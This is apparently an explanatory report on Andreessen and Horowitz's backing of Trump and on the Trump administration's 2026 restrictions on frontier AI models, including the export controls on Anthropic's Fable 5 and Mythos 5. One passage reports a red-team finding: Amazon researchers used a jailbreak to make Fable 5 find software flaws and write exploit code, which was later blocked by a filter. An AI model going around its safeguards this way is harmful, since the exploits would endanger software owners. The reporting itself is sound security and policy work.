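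The two men had access to the Biden White House that few investors get. They met the president's chief of staff, national security adviser and Commerce Secretary, and disliked what they heard. Masnick also suggests that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. The dinner cannot explain the AI plank's main promise, because Trump had promised repeal long before it. The founders' silence when Trump later restricted AI models himself gives Masnick's case some support.

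The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the beliefs were sincere. Andreessen's record supports this view on AI, at least, since he was making similar arguments in 2023, when he had no candidate to promote. But an investor can sincerely believe that a rule is bad for the country while also knowing that it is bad for his firm and resenting the officials who will not discuss it with him. AI policy was probably one substantial reason among several. Even if Biden had withdrawn the order in June 2024, the founders would still have had the tax plan and the crypto cases to object to.

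### Reactions in the firm and the industry

Horowitz was still critical of Biden when he donated to Harris, a gift that Fortune reported on 5 October 2024. In his note to a16z's staff, he called the Biden administration exceptionally destructive on technology policy, especially crypto and AI. He was hopeful after several conversations with Harris and her team, but the firm would not change its position because she had not yet announced her policies.

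Horowitz's gift to Harris fits poorly with his description of his firm's people as one-issue voters, because he gave it out of friendship before he knew her policy on that issue. The gift also suggests that he did not think a Democratic president would necessarily continue Biden's AI policy.

Andreessen gave only to Trump's side. On top of his $4.5 million, he gave $844,600 to a joint committee of the Trump campaign and the Republican Party, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. He gave $3 million to another pro-Trump fund in spring 2025. After the election he spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, where he helped interview candidates for government jobs.

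Other well-known investors and founders backed Trump, including Musk, Sacks and Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril. Andreessen told Rogan that Silicon Valley now had two kinds of dinner party and that he was no longer welcome at one of them.

Many venture capitalists supported Harris instead. A group called VCs for Kamala started in July 2024, and hundreds of investors, including Hoffman, eventually signed its pledge to support her. The signers described themselves as in favour of business and technological progress, and argued that their industry would collapse without democracy and trustworthy institutions. The pledge didn't mention a position on the 2023 order, so someone could sign it and still think the order was a mistake. Similarly, someone could give money to Trump because of taxes or crypto and have no opinion about AI.

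When Biden signed the order, Altman said that it had "some great parts" but that the government should take care not to slow down smaller companies and research teams. Andreessen and Horowitz shared his worry about small companies, but Altman did not think it was a reason to scrap the order.

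## Whether Trump's AI policy was lighter than Biden's

Andreessen and Horowitz's case for Trump over Biden depends partly on what Trump did in office. For about 15 months he gave them most of what they wanted on AI. Then, in spring 2026, his officials began deciding who could use the newest American models, which Biden's officials had never done.

### What the founders got in 2025

On the July 2024 podcast, Andreessen said that he and Horowitz had gone through the Republican AI plank with Trump at dinner and "confirmed all this", according to Techdirt's transcript. Horowitz recalled that Trump had called AI "very scary" but insisted on beating China.

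Trump kept the main promise on his first day by revoking Biden's 2023 order. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to find and undo measures taken under it and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI plan. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped Biden's export rule for chips and model weights. In June it renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Vice President JD Vance had already told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

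The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open weights and proposed ways to make computing power easier for startups to get, both of which suited a16z. It also called for the renamed centre to test the most capable ("frontier") models for national security risks. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

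Sriram Krishnan left a16z, where he was a partner, to become Trump's senior White House policy adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, the firm's longtime managing partner, took over the federal personnel office. The administration's AI policies in 2025 closely matched the firm's agenda, but most large technology companies also wanted relief from state laws, so it is hard to say how much influence a16z had.

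### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. Anthropic had given it to about 50 companies and wanted to add about 70 more, but the White House objected. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific legal power to stop the company, so Anthropic could in theory have gone ahead. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models.

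Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May, but postponed the signing while executives were on their way to the ceremony. Kahn (2026) reported that David Sacks, who had recently left his White House job, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lobbied against the order. The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

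Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to set a threshold for AI models' hacking ability. The developer of a model above the threshold, called a "covered frontier model", may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since that period comes before the partners' access.

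All of this is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. That wording does not stop officials from using other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

### The controls on Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in real time, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It therefore switched off both models for everyone.

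Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to demonstrate them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

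The department relied on export law. It can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export, without the usual public consultation. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found two weaknesses in this use of the law. One of the provisions the department cited covers military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Technology also counts as exported in this way only if someone releases it, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The department might answer that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which Andreessen and Horowitz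 had accused Biden's officials of ignoring.

Lawfare was more favorable to the department and called the legal framework "facially plausible", but it published that view before the letter became public. Biden's export rule would have created a category for model weights, which might have given the department a stronger legal basis if Trump had kept the rule.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June the department let more than 100 approved companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. It also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but did not say what would lead him to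 do so.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. The government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 partners the next day.

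In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company had sent the government a list of customers and received comments, but they could not explain how officials made their choices. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared a wider release after technical tests and that OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. No law required OpenAI to accept the 13-day delay, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

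The review of OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was calmer. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development under its own safety rules and told the administration. Officials then examined the model. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Sam Altman said the review was voluntary, but added that "we of course did it". OpenAI published its safety report on Astra on 3 September. The known delay was OpenAI's own decision, so Astra is weak evidence that Trump's officials were holding models back.

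### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to decide how the voluntary reviews would work. They finished on time but did not publish the result. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft and suggested changes in July. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly left out of the briefings. More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the document.

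Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models. The exemption makes the secrecy less of a problem for many startups. But a startup with a powerful closed model would have to ask the government whether the framework covered the model, while its largest competitors had helped edit the text.

The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. At the start of December 2026, there was no federal law on frontier models, and developers faced the June order, this framework and the possibility of another letter from the Commerce Department.

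### The two sets of rules

| | Biden's 2023 order | Trump's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters | Developers of models above a secret threshold for hacking ability; open models reportedly exempt |
| What developers must report | Training plans, security of the weights and results of safety tests | Nothing under the June order, though they can let officials test the model |
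| Can officials delay a release? | No | Not under the June order, but they have done so through export law and informal requests |
| Are the criteria public? | Yes | No |
| Cost to a startup | None below the threshold; paperwork above it | No direct cost for most, but they can suddenly lose a model they depend on |

As written, Trump's June order is lighter than Biden's because developers can choose whether to participate, whereas Biden's order imposed requirements. Techdirt noted in late June that Meta had refused to let officials vet its models, which reportedly infuriated the administration. The export controls and the request to OpenAI imposed a heavier burden than the June order did.

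Delay is expensive for a developer. Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's AI Action Plan, argued in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that a company earns back a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, the 18 days Anthropic lost were 15% of it. The paperwork under Biden's proposed reporting rule would have cost a company far less than such a delay.

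Few startups train frontier models, but many build products on them. A startup that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening without warning. Spencer Fane now advises customers to make sure they can switch to another model, which is harder for a company with only a few engineers.

Five Democratic senators warned that this uncertainty would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price was the bigger reason companies chose those models, although he agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" made matters worse. The uncertainty therefore harms startups, but it is hard to measure how much.

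### Second thoughts in the industry

By late June, some AI executives said they missed having rules. Executives at frontier companies told Politico that Trump's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). One called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". An adviser said companies were afraid to press for clearer rules in case the government retaliated.

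These people spoke anonymously while Fable 5 was still offline, and they worked for or with the companies that the controls had hurt most. They may have felt differently once both companies could sell their models again. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Politico that the government was close to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but both companies' models were on general release within about two weeks.

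Ball's criticism carries more weight because he had worked for Trump, though he was about to join OpenAI. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the supposedly voluntary order had produced an involuntary licensing system, and that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to get approval. He told Politico that officials had entirely legitimate worries but were probably overreacting.

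Masnick wrote in Techdirt that Trump had built "a much dumber and much worse version" of what the founders had accused Biden of doing, and asked sarcastically whether they were now admitting their mistake. The technology analyst Evans (2026) mocked safety campaigners for asking for restrictions for years and then objecting to the ones they got. He also mocked some technology investors for having told people to vote for Trump on the grounds that Biden stood for arbitrary regulation. Evans called the policy "a mess", but thought it was reasonable to act on the hacking threat.

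Andreessen commented indirectly on AI regulation in June, in a satirical post that, according to Coinlive, set two stories side by side. In one, regulators like today's would have banned horse-drawn carriages. In the other, regulation brings safety, order and an enormous compliance industry.

The post could express regret that the government he had helped elect was now regulating AI, or it could be an attack on Anthropic and others whose warnings had encouraged officials to act. The second reading fits his record better, because he had been criticising such warnings since 2023 and was still advising Trump. Neither reading implies that he thought he had endorsed the wrong candidate.

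### In defence of the endorsement

Defenders of the endorsement can say that the technology changed. No model in July 2024 could do what Mythos did, and Horowitz had not ruled out regulation. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," he said on the podcast. Trump's officials did roughly that. But when the Commerce Department cut off access to whole models, including for customers who had done nothing wrong, it broke Andreessen's rule that only the use of AI should be regulated.

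The controls also applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, while the startups that the founders said they were defending did not have to submit anything. This is a good argument if the worry is paperwork, but it is weaker by the standards of a16z, which wants startups to join the leading developers. A startup that joined them in 2026 would face a secret threshold and possibly a sudden ban.

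A Democratic president might have gone further. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, fiercely criticizes Trump's policy but concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. It recommends that Congress consider giving presidents a clear power to restrict models temporarily, subject to court review. Harris could well have sought a formal licensing law after seeing what Mythos could do, and such a law might have lasted much longer than 18 days.

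But she would probably have been better prepared. Saif Khan blamed the confusion in June on officials who had dismissed the risks and so hired no experts. Under the 2023 order, the Commerce Department would have been collecting companies' test results for more than two years by the time Anthropic announced Mythos, and might have seen less need to act on 90 minutes' notice.
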